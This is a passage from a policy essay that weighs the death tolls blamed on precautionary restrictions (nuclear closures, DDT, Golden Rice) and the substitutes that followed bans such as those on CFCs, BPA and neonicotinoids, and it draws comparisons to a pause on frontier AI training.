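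The slowdown in construction may even have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. With few new reactors to replace them, companies ran old ones past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older, relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of past incidents, they predict that older reactors and earlier designs have more accidents. But the much safer third generation of reactors did not arrive until 1996, so in the ten years after Chernobyl, more construction would mainly have added reactors of existing types.

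### Why construction stopped

The largest uncertainty in the worldwide figure is whether anyone would have built the 389 reactors if Chernobyl had not happened. Makarin and colleagues extend the earlier trend, which adds 173 reactors in the United States, where there were 90 in 1985. But American power companies stopped ordering reactors in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island and eight years before Chernobyl. The reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered about a decade earlier, so American growth would have slowed sharply around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

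The retreat from nuclear power happened partly because electricity demand stopped growing as fast as planners had expected. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that by 2016 the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors. According to Scientific American, 500 would have covered average consumption that year. Cost was another reason. Companies around the world have abandoned 90 partly built reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. Two in South Carolina were abandoned in 2017 after long delays, and the estimate for a similar pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction.

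High costs were partly due to precaution, however. Regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants cost more to build where environmental politics was stronger, while coal plants did not. This suggests that local opposition raised costs, although states with strong environmental movements may also have had higher wages or stricter courts. Some of the extra spending also improved safety.

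Makarin and colleagues emphasise a different cause, lobbying by competitors. American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle. Members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making many more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not. This is good evidence that coal and oil interests took advantage of the accident, but it does not show how many reactors they stopped.

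Public fear also influenced voting. In *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, Mehic (2023) found that Swedish voters in places with more fallout from Chernobyl were more likely to vote for the Green Party. Part of this fear was distrust of the people in charge. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank, writes that the public came to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and decisions made by too few people.

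Attributing deaths to precaution requires separating the effects of restrictions from those of economics, because removing a restriction would not bring back a reactor that nobody wanted to pay for.

| Why a reactor is missing | Example | How much to blame on precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The government closed or banned it | Germany after 2011 | All the deaths from replacing its electricity, minus those from accidents avoided |
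| Safety rules made it too expensive | Requirements that changed during construction | A share that depends on how much the rules added to the cost |
| Competitors lobbied against it | Donations from fossil fuel companies | Only the part that worked by producing restrictions |
| Demand was too low or the project was badly run | The end of American orders in 1978 | None, unless safety rules caused the problem |

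Nobody has divided the 389 reactors among these rows. If a quarter of them would have existed without restrictions, the rough figure of 960,000 deaths falls to 240,000, which is still a great many people. But the quarter is only an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

### Closing reactors and not building them

The claim that precaution about nuclear power killed people is well supported where governments closed working reactors without a clean replacement ready. These reactors were cheap to run, and hourly records show what replaced them. In Germany the closures probably caused hundreds of deaths a year, and perhaps over a thousand. In Japan they probably caused at least several hundred over four years, and many thousands if deaths from the energy-saving campaigns are counted. In both countries the expected number of deaths from the accidents avoided was much smaller.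 American closures had similar effects. Neidell and colleagues cite research showing that particle pollution rose after reactors shut in the years following Three Mile Island.

The claim about reactors that were never built is weaker. More nuclear power would almost certainly have meant cleaner air, so not building them probably led to deaths, possibly more than in Germany and Japan combined. But nobody knows the number to within a factor of ten, or how much of it to blame on precaution. Neidell and colleagues also distinguish existing plants from new ones, because an existing plant costs little to run while a new one is expensive to build.

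A pause on frontier AI training would be more like a halt to building nuclear plants, because the harm would come from better models arriving late. That harm would be hard to estimate for the same reasons as the 318 million, including uncertainty about whether companies would have built those models without the pause. An order to withdraw AI systems that hospitals already relied on would be more like Germany's closures, and the resulting harm would be easier to measure.

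## Deaths attributed to restrictions on DDT and Golden Rice

Critics of precaution cite two other death tolls about as often as the nuclear ones, though these losses had largely other causes. They say that millions of people died of malaria because of a ban on the insecticide DDT, and that India lost about 1.4 million years of life in a decade because of opposition to Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Still, malaria did increase in South Africa after the country stopped using DDT, and a court case has held up Golden Rice in the Philippines since 2024.

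### The claim that a DDT ban killed millions

Workers spray DDT on the inside walls of houses to protect people from malaria. A mosquito that rests on the wall after biting someone dies before it can pass the parasite on. From the mid-1940s, this cheap, long-lasting treatment helped eliminate malaria from the United States and southern Europe. Farmers used far more DDT on crops, and in *Silent Spring* (1962) the biologist Rachel Carson described how it built up in animals and killed birds.

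The accusation that environmentalists caused millions of malaria deaths began with Steven Milloy in the early 1990s, according to The New Republic's *Who's Afraid Of DDT?*. Milloy's later book supplied many of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and Tickner examined. His website ran a "malaria clock" that counted malaria deaths worldwide since the American ban on DDT in 1972. The Christian Science Monitor's *Smearing Rachel Carson* quotes a 2003 magazine article called "Rachel Carson's Ecological Genocide" and notes that some people blame Carson for more deaths than Hitler. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit revived the accusation in 2017. The economist John Quiggin replied that the supposed worldwide ban was "non-existent" (Quiggin (2017), in *A double disaster for science and public health*).

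The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a milder version of the claim. According to a Slate article reproduced in its *Rachel Carson Didn’t Kill Millions of Africans*, the institute accepts that Carson did not call for a ban on pesticides but argues that bad publicity from her book stopped African countries from using DDT against malaria.

### What the rules prohibited

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1972 order on DDT exempted disease control, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). The order's text, reprinted by timpanogos.blog (2014), left open the possibility of using DDT on green peppers, onions and sweet potatoes. In 1974 the agency let Massachusetts use DDT against rabid bats, according to an EPA list of notices. The United States had eliminated malaria by the early 1950s. American companies continued to export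 DDT into the 1980s.

Limits on crop spraying may even have helped malaria control, because mosquitoes that breed near sprayed fields are repeatedly exposed to the insecticide and the survivors pass on their resistance. According to the EPA's history of DDT, the US government began withdrawing uses of the chemical in the late 1950s, partly because many insects had become resistant to it.

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, came closer to a worldwide ban. It prohibits every use of DDT except disease control and commits countries to phase out that use eventually. Quiggin and Tim Lambert point out in Prospect that people loosely call this commitment a ban. According to the treaty's secretariat, BRS Conventions, countries may still make and use DDT for public health where they have no safer, effective and affordable alternative, as long as they report what they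 use.

Neither the American order nor the treaty prohibited health ministries from spraying houses with DDT. Restrictions could still have led to less spraying if donors refused to pay for DDT, or if governments treated the treaty's long-term goal as an immediate requirement. Several countries did stop spraying, for different reasons.

### Sri Lanka and India

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, reported about 2.8 million malaria cases in 1946, when it had just begun spraying DDT. In 1963 it reported 17. The government stopped spraying the next year, as the World Health Organization's eradication plan recommended once cases were close to zero. Health workers were then supposed to find and treat each remaining patient before mosquitoes could spread the infection.

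Health workers in Sri Lanka missed too many malaria cases to contain the disease. Low rainfall left pools in the riverbeds where the local mosquito breeds, and gem miners carried the parasite around the island. The country reported about 440,000 cases in 1968 and 540,000 in 1969, though most were a type of malaria that rarely kills. The government resumed spraying DDT, but mosquitoes soon became resistant, and in the mid-1970s it began switching to another insecticide, malathion.

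Sri Lanka's experience shows that stopping DDT spraying too early can bring malaria back. But the government stopped eight years before the American order restricting DDT, to save money and because it thought malaria was nearly eliminated, so the case doesn't show that environmental rules caused the resurgence.

Quiggin and Lambert blame the failure of the worldwide eradication campaign largely on overuse of insecticides, which bred resistance as Carson had warned. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway make a similar argument in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) and describe the attack on Carson as part of a wider effort to discredit regulation. India is better evidence for the point about resistance than Sri Lanka. It never stopped using DDT against malaria, yet its reported cases rose from about 50,000 in 1961 to 6.4 million in 1976, though shortages of money and insecticide also contributed.

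### South Africa without DDT

South Africa is the critics' best case, because it gave up DDT while the chemical still worked. In 1996 its malaria programme switched to pyrethroids, a newer family of insecticides. One reason was environmental concern, and another was that DDT leaves marks on walls, which led householders to plaster over it.

| Year | Reported cases (rounded) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
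| 1995 | 8,800 | DDT still in use |
| 1996 | 27,000 | Heavy rain; the switch to pyrethroids |
| 1999 | 51,000 | A pyrethroid-resistant mosquito had returned |
| 2000 | 64,600 | Regional floods; DDT brought back |
| 2001 | 26,500 | A new drug in the worst-affected province |
| 2002 | 15,600 | Spraying and the new drug continued |

The 1996 rise came so soon after the switch that the new insecticide probably had little to do with it. The insecticide more likely contributed to the later rise. DDT had driven the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* out of South Africa decades earlier. In 1999 researchers found it inside sprayed houses near the Mozambican border, and their tests showed that it survived pyrethroids but not DDT.

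The parasite had also become resistant to the standard malaria drug. By 2000 the drug was failing in most patients in KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-affected province, so people stayed infectious for longer. The province switched to a far more effective drug combination, artemether-lumefantrine, in early 2001. Meanwhile, a joint programme with Mozambique had begun spraying houses across the border with an insecticide that was neither DDT nor a pyrethroid. Cases in KwaZulu-Natal fell from about 42,000 in 2000 to about 9,000 in 2001. Karen Barnes and colleagues credited both the drug and the spraying in a 2005 study. The two were introduced within months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

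Even so, the mosquito's resistance is good reason to think that dropping DDT made the epidemic worse. South Africa still sprays DDT in some places and pyrethroids in others to slow the growth of resistance, according to a government answer to parliament published by People's Assembly.

### Pressure from donors

The entomologist Donald Roberts, the DDT campaigner Richard Tren and the lawyer Amir Attaran made a more careful case than Milloy. They argued that aid agencies and environmental groups had pressed poor countries to stop spraying, a claim that does not depend on a legal ban. In 2000 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that Mozambique had not been using DDT because donors, who provided 80 percent of its health budget, would not allow it.

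Roger Bate, who campaigned alongside Tren, describes the treaty talks in *DDT works*, his reply to Quiggin and Lambert in Prospect. In 1997 the World Health Assembly passed a resolution to restrict insecticides in public health, and several large environmental organisations wanted a total ban on DDT by 2007. Several hundred malaria scientists and some southern African health ministries objected, and the treaty kept the exemption. According to Africa Fighting Malaria, Tren and Bate's group, the European Union later asked for a timeline for ending DDT use, but African countries and India refused.

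In 1997, Roberts and colleagues compared malaria rates with house-spraying rates in South America and found that malaria rose where governments sprayed less. Between 1993 and 1995, Ecuador increased its use of DDT and cut its malaria rate by 61 percent, while countries that had recently stopped spraying reported large increases. Other changes could also have raised malaria rates, since governments short of money tend to cut clinics along with spraying, and settlers were moving into malarial parts of the Amazon in the same years. The study makes it likely that less spraying meant more malaria, but it can't show how much of the decline in spraying came from environmental pressure rather than from lack of money or the World Health Organization's shift towards treating patients.

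### The risks of DDT itself

The EPA cancelled DDT because it harmed wildlife and might harm people. The evidence that it harms people has since become stronger. In 2007 Barbara Cohn and colleagues tested blood that Californian women had given around 1960. Among women young enough to have been exposed before the age of 14, those with the most DDT in their blood were about five times as likely to develop breast cancer before 50 as those with the least. The study covered only 129 women with cancer, so the true ratio could be much lower. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

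Spraying houses with DDT exposes families at home, so its health risks apply to malaria control as well as farming. Some studies had linked DDT to premature birth and shorter breastfeeding, both of which increase infant deaths. In 2003, Aimin Chen and Walter Rogan calculated that if DDT caused both, spraying would lead to about as many extra infant deaths as effective malaria control prevented. Their assumption may be wrong, and the calculation leaves out older children and adults saved from malaria. But estimates of the deaths caused by giving up DDT should subtract any deaths that spraying would have caused, which the claims of millions of deaths fail to do.

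DDT use is now declining. An expert group reviews every two years whether countries still need DDT, and its latest meeting was due in September 2026, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. IISD reported that an earlier review found DDT was still needed in places without effective or safer alternatives. *DDT last mile in the global phaseout of its use* (van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to end the remaining use.

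### Golden Rice and the deficiency it targets

Rice plants make beta-carotene in their leaves but not in the grain. The human body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A. In 1999 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer produced a prototype of Golden Rice, with added genes that made the grain produce beta-carotene and turned it yellow. They arranged for poor farmers to get the technology at no extra cost and to be free to save the seed.

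Vitamin A deficiency affects children who eat little besides rice. It damages their eyes and weakens their resistance to measles and other infections. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from it each year, and more than half of them die within a year, according to *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014).

These two agricultural economists also produced the best-known estimate of the harm from delay. A commentator in Scientific American used it in *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* to argue that the rice had been ready, apart from regulatory approval, to start saving millions of lives. The Genetic Literacy Project (2014) turned the estimate's 1.4 million life years into 1.4 million lives in its headline.

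### How Wesseler and Zilberman reached their figures

The study contains two separate calculations for India. One estimates the lost years of healthy life:

1. Vitamin A deficiency costs India about 2.3 million years of healthy life annually, including the deaths of about 71,600 children.
2. In a pessimistic forecast that they took from earlier research, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9 percent.
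3. They assumed that India could have introduced the rice in 2002. Counting later years at a discount of about 3 percent a year, a programme starting in 2002 would save 5.57 million years of healthy life, and one starting in 2012 would save 4.14 million.
4. The difference is 1.42 million, or 2.04 million without discounting.

If deaths would have fallen by the same 9 percent, the delay led to the deaths of about 6,400 children a year, or 64,000 over the decade. The figure of 1.4 million lives is over 20 times too high even if everything else in the study is right.

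The other calculation puts a price on the government's fears. Wesseler and Zilberman supposed that a government could approve the rice now or wait until it learned whether the dangers were real. At $500 for each year of healthy life, and after subtracting the cost of publicity and breeding, they valued approval at *N* = $2.76 billion. A government that weighs costs and benefits would wait only if it thought the possible harm was at least

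*G* = *N* × (*μ* + (1 − *q*)*h*) / (*μ* + *h*)

Here *μ* is the discount rate of about 0.03, *h* = 0.1 means that an answer takes ten years on average, and *q* = 0.5 is the chance that the fears prove groundless. The fraction comes to 0.61, so *G* is about $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year when spread over ten years. Because India did not approve the rice, they concluded that its government must have feared costs at least that large. They called the sum the "economic power" of the opposition.

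They inferred those fears from the delay, assuming that the government had a finished rice available and chose to wait. If breeders had no finished rice to offer, the lack of approval isn't evidence of what the government feared. The sum also depends on how the model treats uncertainty, and their other versions give results from $0.63 billion to $1.74 billion.

The life-year estimate does not depend on this model, but it depends on the starting date and the burden of deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman held that burden constant, although the death rate of young children in India fell by about a third between 2002 and 2012. It's also uncertain how many deaths extra vitamin A prevents. Early trials of capsules suggested they cut child deaths by almost a quarter. DEVTA, a much larger trial of about a million Indian children, found a reduction of only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance.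 Some nutrition researchers doubt that its staff delivered the capsules reliably. However, Wesseler and Zilberman chose the pessimistic forecast, and the optimistic one would give a much larger loss.

### Whether the rice was ready

In 2016, the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover examined the history of Golden Rice in the Philippines, where work on it was most advanced, and found little support for the claim that activists had delayed it. Protesters had destroyed a small trial plot in 2013, but it was one of several. The developers had not yet asked the Philippine regulator for permission to sell the rice, because they did not have a variety that farmers would want.

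Breeding problems explain part of the delay in releasing Golden Rice. The 1999 prototype contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a version with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to choose one insertion of the new genes, at one place in the rice genome, and cross it into local varieties. In field trials that ended in 2013, plants with the chosen insertion yielded less than ordinary rice, so the International Rice Research Institute switched to another. In 2017, Indian researchers found that the abandoned insertion had disrupted a gene that rice needs for normal growth.

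Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied to Stone and other critics that they had based the 2002 date on the expectations of experienced breeders and genetic engineers. They also argued that regulation had caused part of the breeding delay. Each insertion needs its own expensive approval, so developers committed to one when they could have tested several at once. This is a good argument that regulation made the failed insertion a bigger setback, but it doesn't justify the 2002 date. The experts' forecast was too optimistic because developers would still have needed several years to raise the beta-carotene content and breed the trait into Indian varieties.

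Opposition could have done harm even without an application for approval, because developers may not finish a product they expect a government to refuse. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that India had the scientists to develop Golden Rice but did not consider it because of domestic opposition.

### Approval and a court ruling in the Philippines

The Philippines is the only country whose government has decided whether farmers may grow a finished variety of Golden Rice. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States judged it safe to eat in 2018. The Philippine authorities approved it as food in December 2019 and allowed farmers to grow it in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety.

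Zagado, Romero and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for PhilRice, describe the rollout in *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines*. It began with 1.33 hectares of seed crop in 2022, and by the second half of 2023 farmers were growing 117 hectares. Average yields ranged from 3.2 to 3.9 tonnes per hectare, which the developers consider comparable to popular varieties. The rice could supply at least 30 percent of a young child's average vitamin A requirement. In a survey of 694 households at risk of deficiency, 97 percent said they would eat it regularly, though they had received free samples and the survey did not test their health.

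MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, had joined Greenpeace and others in asking the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and a genetically modified eggplant that resists insects. In April 2023 the court issued a writ in their favour to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment (Servallos 2023, *SC issues writ vs GMO golden rice, eggplant*). It left the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence, and that court revoked the growing permits for both crops on 17 April 2024.

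The judges cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects (Pulta 2024, *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*). The Rio Declaration uses that phrase to state the weak precautionary principle, but the court applied the strong one. It halted the crops until government agencies submitted proof of safety, and in August 2024 it wrote that there was "no evidence that would show that GMOs do not pose greater risks" than ordinary crops (Kershen 2025, *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts*). It also had a narrower reason, finding that regulators had no system for monitoring the crops after release, although their own rules required one.

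In *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed*, the Philippine science academy (NAST PHL) objected that the ruling "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations. The Philippine Star (2024) reported that PhilRice had asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. Kershen, a law professor who favours these crops, thought in May 2025 that the ruling was suspended during the appeal. But in May 2026, Zagado and colleagues wrote that expansion would still have to wait until the rice was clear of legal cases.

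The ruling did not become a general ban on modified crops. The April version also blocked every new application involving them, but the court removed that part in August because the other crops' developers had not had a hearing. Filipino farmers plant about 709,000 hectares of modified maize. In April 2026 the government approved a different modified rice enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG wants that approval suspended too and argues that malnutrition comes from poverty, which higher wages would address better than new seeds (Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026)).

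### Three errors behind the large figures

The claims about DDT and Golden Rice exaggerate in similar ways, and the exaggerations multiply. The number of deaths that a restriction caused is roughly

*D* × *c* × *e* × *s*

where *D* is the number of people who died of the disease, *c* is the share of them who lived where the restriction applied, *e* is the share of those people whom the technology would have saved, and *s* is the share of the technology's absence that the restriction caused.

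Treating a partial restriction as a total one means setting *c* to 1, as Milloy's malaria clock did. Resource's *Ban on gmos has a high price* (2015), from Wesseler's university, made the same mistake when it said India refused to import Golden Rice, although no country had any for sale.

Assuming that the technology would have worked on schedule sets *e* too high. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT in countries that kept spraying, and Golden Rice was late partly because the plants grew badly.

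Blaming restrictions for the whole delay sets *s* to 1. In the 1950s, the planners of the malaria eradication campaign left out most of tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur, because they thought eradication there was too difficult. Much of the region therefore went without large-scale DDT spraying before *Silent Spring* appeared.

If each share is actually one half, a claimed death toll that assumes all three are 1 is eight times too high. If each is one fifth, it is 125 times too high. Estimating the deaths from an AI pause would require estimating the same three shares.

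### Smaller claims that the evidence supports

Giving up DDT can cause deaths where it still works and its replacement does not. South Africa recorded roughly 1,100 malaria deaths from 1997 to 2000, and the switch from DDT to pyrethroids probably caused a substantial part of them. Donor pressure to stop using DDT may have done more harm in poorer countries with far more malaria, such as Mozambique, but nobody has produced a reliable count of the deaths.

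For Golden Rice, the strongest claim concerns the years when the finished product was waiting for permission. The developers applied for field trials and food use in 2017 and received permission to grow the rice commercially in 2021. The court case has held it up again since April 2024. These delays account for about seven of the nearly 25 years since 2002, and any system of safety review would have taken some of those seven years.

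The developers' plan gives an upper limit on how much access to Golden Rice households have lost so far because of the court case. The developers intended to reach 100,000 households in 2024, 160,000 in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026. If they would have met those targets, the case has deprived households of a combined 560,000 years of access. They probably would have reached fewer households. In the two years of the pilot, they served 1,305 households, most of which received 5 kilograms each, and the plan for 2024 required over 13 times as much land as farmers had planted in late 2023.

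## What took the place of banned technologies

When governments restrict a technology, people usually still want what it did for them. South Africa's malaria programme sprayed pyrethroids instead of DDT, and German power companies burned more coal after the country's nuclear reactors closed. A replacement can be better than the original, nearly identical to it, or harmful in some other way, and sometimes the original activity moves abroad. If governments paused frontier AI training, companies would also have substitutes for it, some safer than others.

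### Ozone-depleting gases

Refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam once depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic gases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve production, before scientists had settled what was causing the new ozone hole over Antarctica. They later agreed to phase out CFCs. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances so far at 99.5 percent.

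*Estimation of skin and ocular damage avoided in the United States* estimates that, compared with no controls, the amended Montreal Protocol prevents 443 million cases of skin cancer, 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. *Benefits Montreal Protocol skin cancer rates*, from the American atmospheric chemistry laboratory ACOM, attributes 223 million of those cases and 1.0 million of those deaths to the treaty as first signed. More than half of the lives saved therefore depended on governments later strengthening the treaty.

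These figures rest on an extreme counterfactual. The United States had already ended most use of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and its government would probably have acted eventually as millions of extra cancers appeared. People would also have spent less time in the sun. But even a tenth of the estimated deaths would be 230,000 in one country.

The phase-out was also cheaper than expected for the two main CFCs. In 2000 the economist James Hammitt compared official American forecasts with the prices that followed, and found that the forecasts had been too high for those two but not for a third CFC, which factories used to clean electronics. Companies had already done some work on alternatives. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for them in the 1970s, lost interest around 1980 when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986.

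Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which destroy less ozone, and then with HFCs, which destroy none but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were still an improvement. The HFC that most carmakers chose for air conditioning warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, while the CFC it replaced warms it more than 10,000 times as much. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to a 2022 assessment cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

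The treaty dealt with rival producers by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it and by setting up a fund to help poorer countries switch. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years. These measures did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after the discovery. Inspectors could not have found the cheating in official production figures, but anyone with the right instruments can measure a gas in the air.

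The treaty's main remaining gap is an exemption for gases that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. More of these gases leak than governments expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that these leaks, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, but CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to the weather and says recovery is still on track.

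### Bisphenol A and its close relatives

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an ingredient of hard plastic bottles, the linings of food cans and the coating on shop receipts. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011 and from receipts in 2020. Many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S (BPS), whose molecule is almost the same shape, and could then label their products "BPA-free".

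Americans' urine samples from 2000 to 2014 contained less BPA and more of its substitute BPS towards the end of the period. By 2013–14, a national survey found BPS in 89 percent of people tested. In 2015, Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 laboratory studies of BPA substitutes. On average, BPS imitated oestrogen about a third as strongly as BPA, although results varied widely, and another substitute, bisphenol F, was about as strong as BPA.

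That may still be a small gain, but nobody knows its size because experts disagree about how harmful BPA is. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, and Germany's risk assessment institute objected that the evidence did not justify such a low limit. The switch to BPS replaced a chemical that scientists had studied for decades with one they had hardly studied, which is the kind of exchange Wildavsky had warned about.

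Regulators have responded by restricting chemicals in groups. In December 2024 the EU adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, along with any other bisphenol that EU law classes as toxic to reproduction, cancer-causing or hormone-disrupting. The ban covers BPS but not bisphenols that nobody has tested. In 2023 five European countries went further and proposed restricting over 10,000 long-lasting fluorine compounds, known as PFAS, as a single group with exemptions for particular uses. A group ban stops companies from replacing one chemical with another in the same group, but it can also restrict useful chemicals. For example, PFAS include some of the gases that manufacturers now use to replace HFCs.

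### Neonicotinoids and the sprays that replaced them

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers usually apply as a seed coating. The growing plant absorbs the chemical, which kills insects that eat the plant but also reaches its nectar and pollen. In 2013, the EU banned the use of three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees, and in 2018 it banned all outdoor use of them.

After the EU restricted neonicotinoids in 2013, many farmers went back to spraying. Jonas Kathage and colleagues surveyed growers of maize, rapeseed and sunflowers in eight European regions and found that they had turned to other insecticides, mostly pyrethroids. Pyrethroids don't linger in nectar as neonicotinoids do, but a spray hits whatever insects are in the field. The cabbage stem flea beetle, the main pest of young rapeseed, was already becoming resistant to pyrethroids.

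An industry-funded study from 2017 estimated that the neonicotinoid ban reduced rapeseed yields by about 4 percent on average. That figure leaves out farmers who stopped growing the crop. Britain grew about 756,000 hectares of rapeseed in 2012 and 307,000 in 2021, though the ban caused only part of this fall, since dry autumns and insecticide-resistant beetles also contributed. Britain now imports more rapeseed, some of it from countries such as Australia where farmers may still use neonicotinoids, so part of the risk to bees has moved abroad.

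Sugar beet growers had fewer alternatives against the aphids that carry a yellowing virus. The French harvest fell by about 30 percent in 2020, when the virus coincided with drought. EU countries had already been issuing emergency permits for banned neonicotinoids. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 permits for sugar beet and judged all of them justified. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not issue such permits for seeds coated with these insecticides. Britain, outside the EU, approved emergency use every year from 2021 to 2024 and refused it in 2025.

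Evidence that the ban helped wildlife is thinner than the evidence that neonicotinoids hurt it. In a 2017 field experiment, Ben Woodcock and colleagues found that honeybee colonies near treated rapeseed did worse in Hungary and Britain but not in Germany. In 2025 Thomas Perrot and colleagues examined bird counts from more than 1,900 sites in France. Before the French ban of 2018, there were about 12 percent fewer insect-eating birds where farmers used the neonicotinoid imidacloprid. By 2022 their numbers at those sites had risen by 2 to 3 percent. Other changes in farming could explain some of this small recovery. It may be slow because neonicotinoids stay in the soil for years, or because the replacement sprays kill insects too. A 2024 study of American bee records linked both neonicotinoids and pyrethroids to the disappearance of wild bees.

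### Lead recycling moves to Mexico

Recyclers melt down old car batteries to recover the lead, and badly run plants poison people who live nearby. In 2009 the United States began to enforce a limit on airborne lead that was one-tenth of the previous limit. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen studied what followed in the United States and Mexico.

Airborne lead fell sharply near the American plants. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose, and Mexican recycling plants increased production. After the rule, the health of babies born within two miles of those plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away. This comparison is convincing because families a few miles apart share the same hospitals and economy. But battery exports had been growing since at least 2004, so the American rule sped up a shift that was already happening.

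The rule probably reduced harm in the United States, but part of that reduction came from shifting harm to Mexican children. Americans who counted only the health effects in their own country would call the rule a success.

### Conditions for a good replacement

| Restriction | Substitute available in advance | What the rule covered | Rival producers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Largely | Named gases, with a procedure for adding more | Nearly every country | Ozone recovering, but HFCs needed limits of their own |
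| BPA | Yes, but almost the same chemical | One chemical in certain products | Imports to the EU also had to comply | BPS spread |
| Neonicotinoids | For some crops | Three insecticides | Foreign growers not covered | More spraying and less rapeseed |
| Lead from battery recycling | Cleaner plants, at a higher cost | Air in the United States | Mexican plants not covered | Some pollution moved |

Substitution worked best where a substitute was available before the ban, the rule covered everything that did the same damage, and competitors had to obey it too. The Montreal Protocol needed several amendments before it covered everything that did the same damage. Its advantage over the BPA rules was that governments met regularly and could add more gases to the list of those it controlled.

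Restrictions also affect whether a substitute is available. DuPont dropped its research into substitutes when it expected no regulation and resumed it when it expected regulation, so a government that announces a restriction early may get a better replacement than one that acts without warning. But early notice also gives everyone time to stockpile.

### What companies would do instead of frontier training

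A pause on training would leave AI companies with their researchers, chips and existing models. They could still improve those models' answers by running them for longer, letting them write out more reasoning or make more attempts. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared 289 software and hacking tasks and found that those which take people longer also require more computation from AI agents. Tests that limit computation can therefore underestimate what a model can do, and someone who uses more might get an old model to do things its developer never saw it do.

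Companies could also look for better algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a rule limits training to a tenth of what a dangerous model would need today. Better algorithms would bring that model under the limit in about 25 months at the lowest estimate and in less than seven months at the highest. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of recent AI progress to algorithms. This progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work, but it would not stop unless the pause also covered research.

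For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict research as well as training. It would still let people use existing models. Adding research to the restrictions resembles the shift from banning BPA to banning bisphenols. Limits on research are also much harder to enforce, since an algorithm can be a few lines of code. Barnett, who works at the same institute, suggests regular interviews with researchers, and thinks a secret programme would have trouble hiring because so few people can advance the frontier.

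Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would remain available whatever the rule. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, but running one takes only a handful, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Users could keep improving these models with further training. They would also have plenty of hardware, since Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the leading developers together probably hold less than half of the world's AI computing power.

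### How soon Chinese companies would catch up

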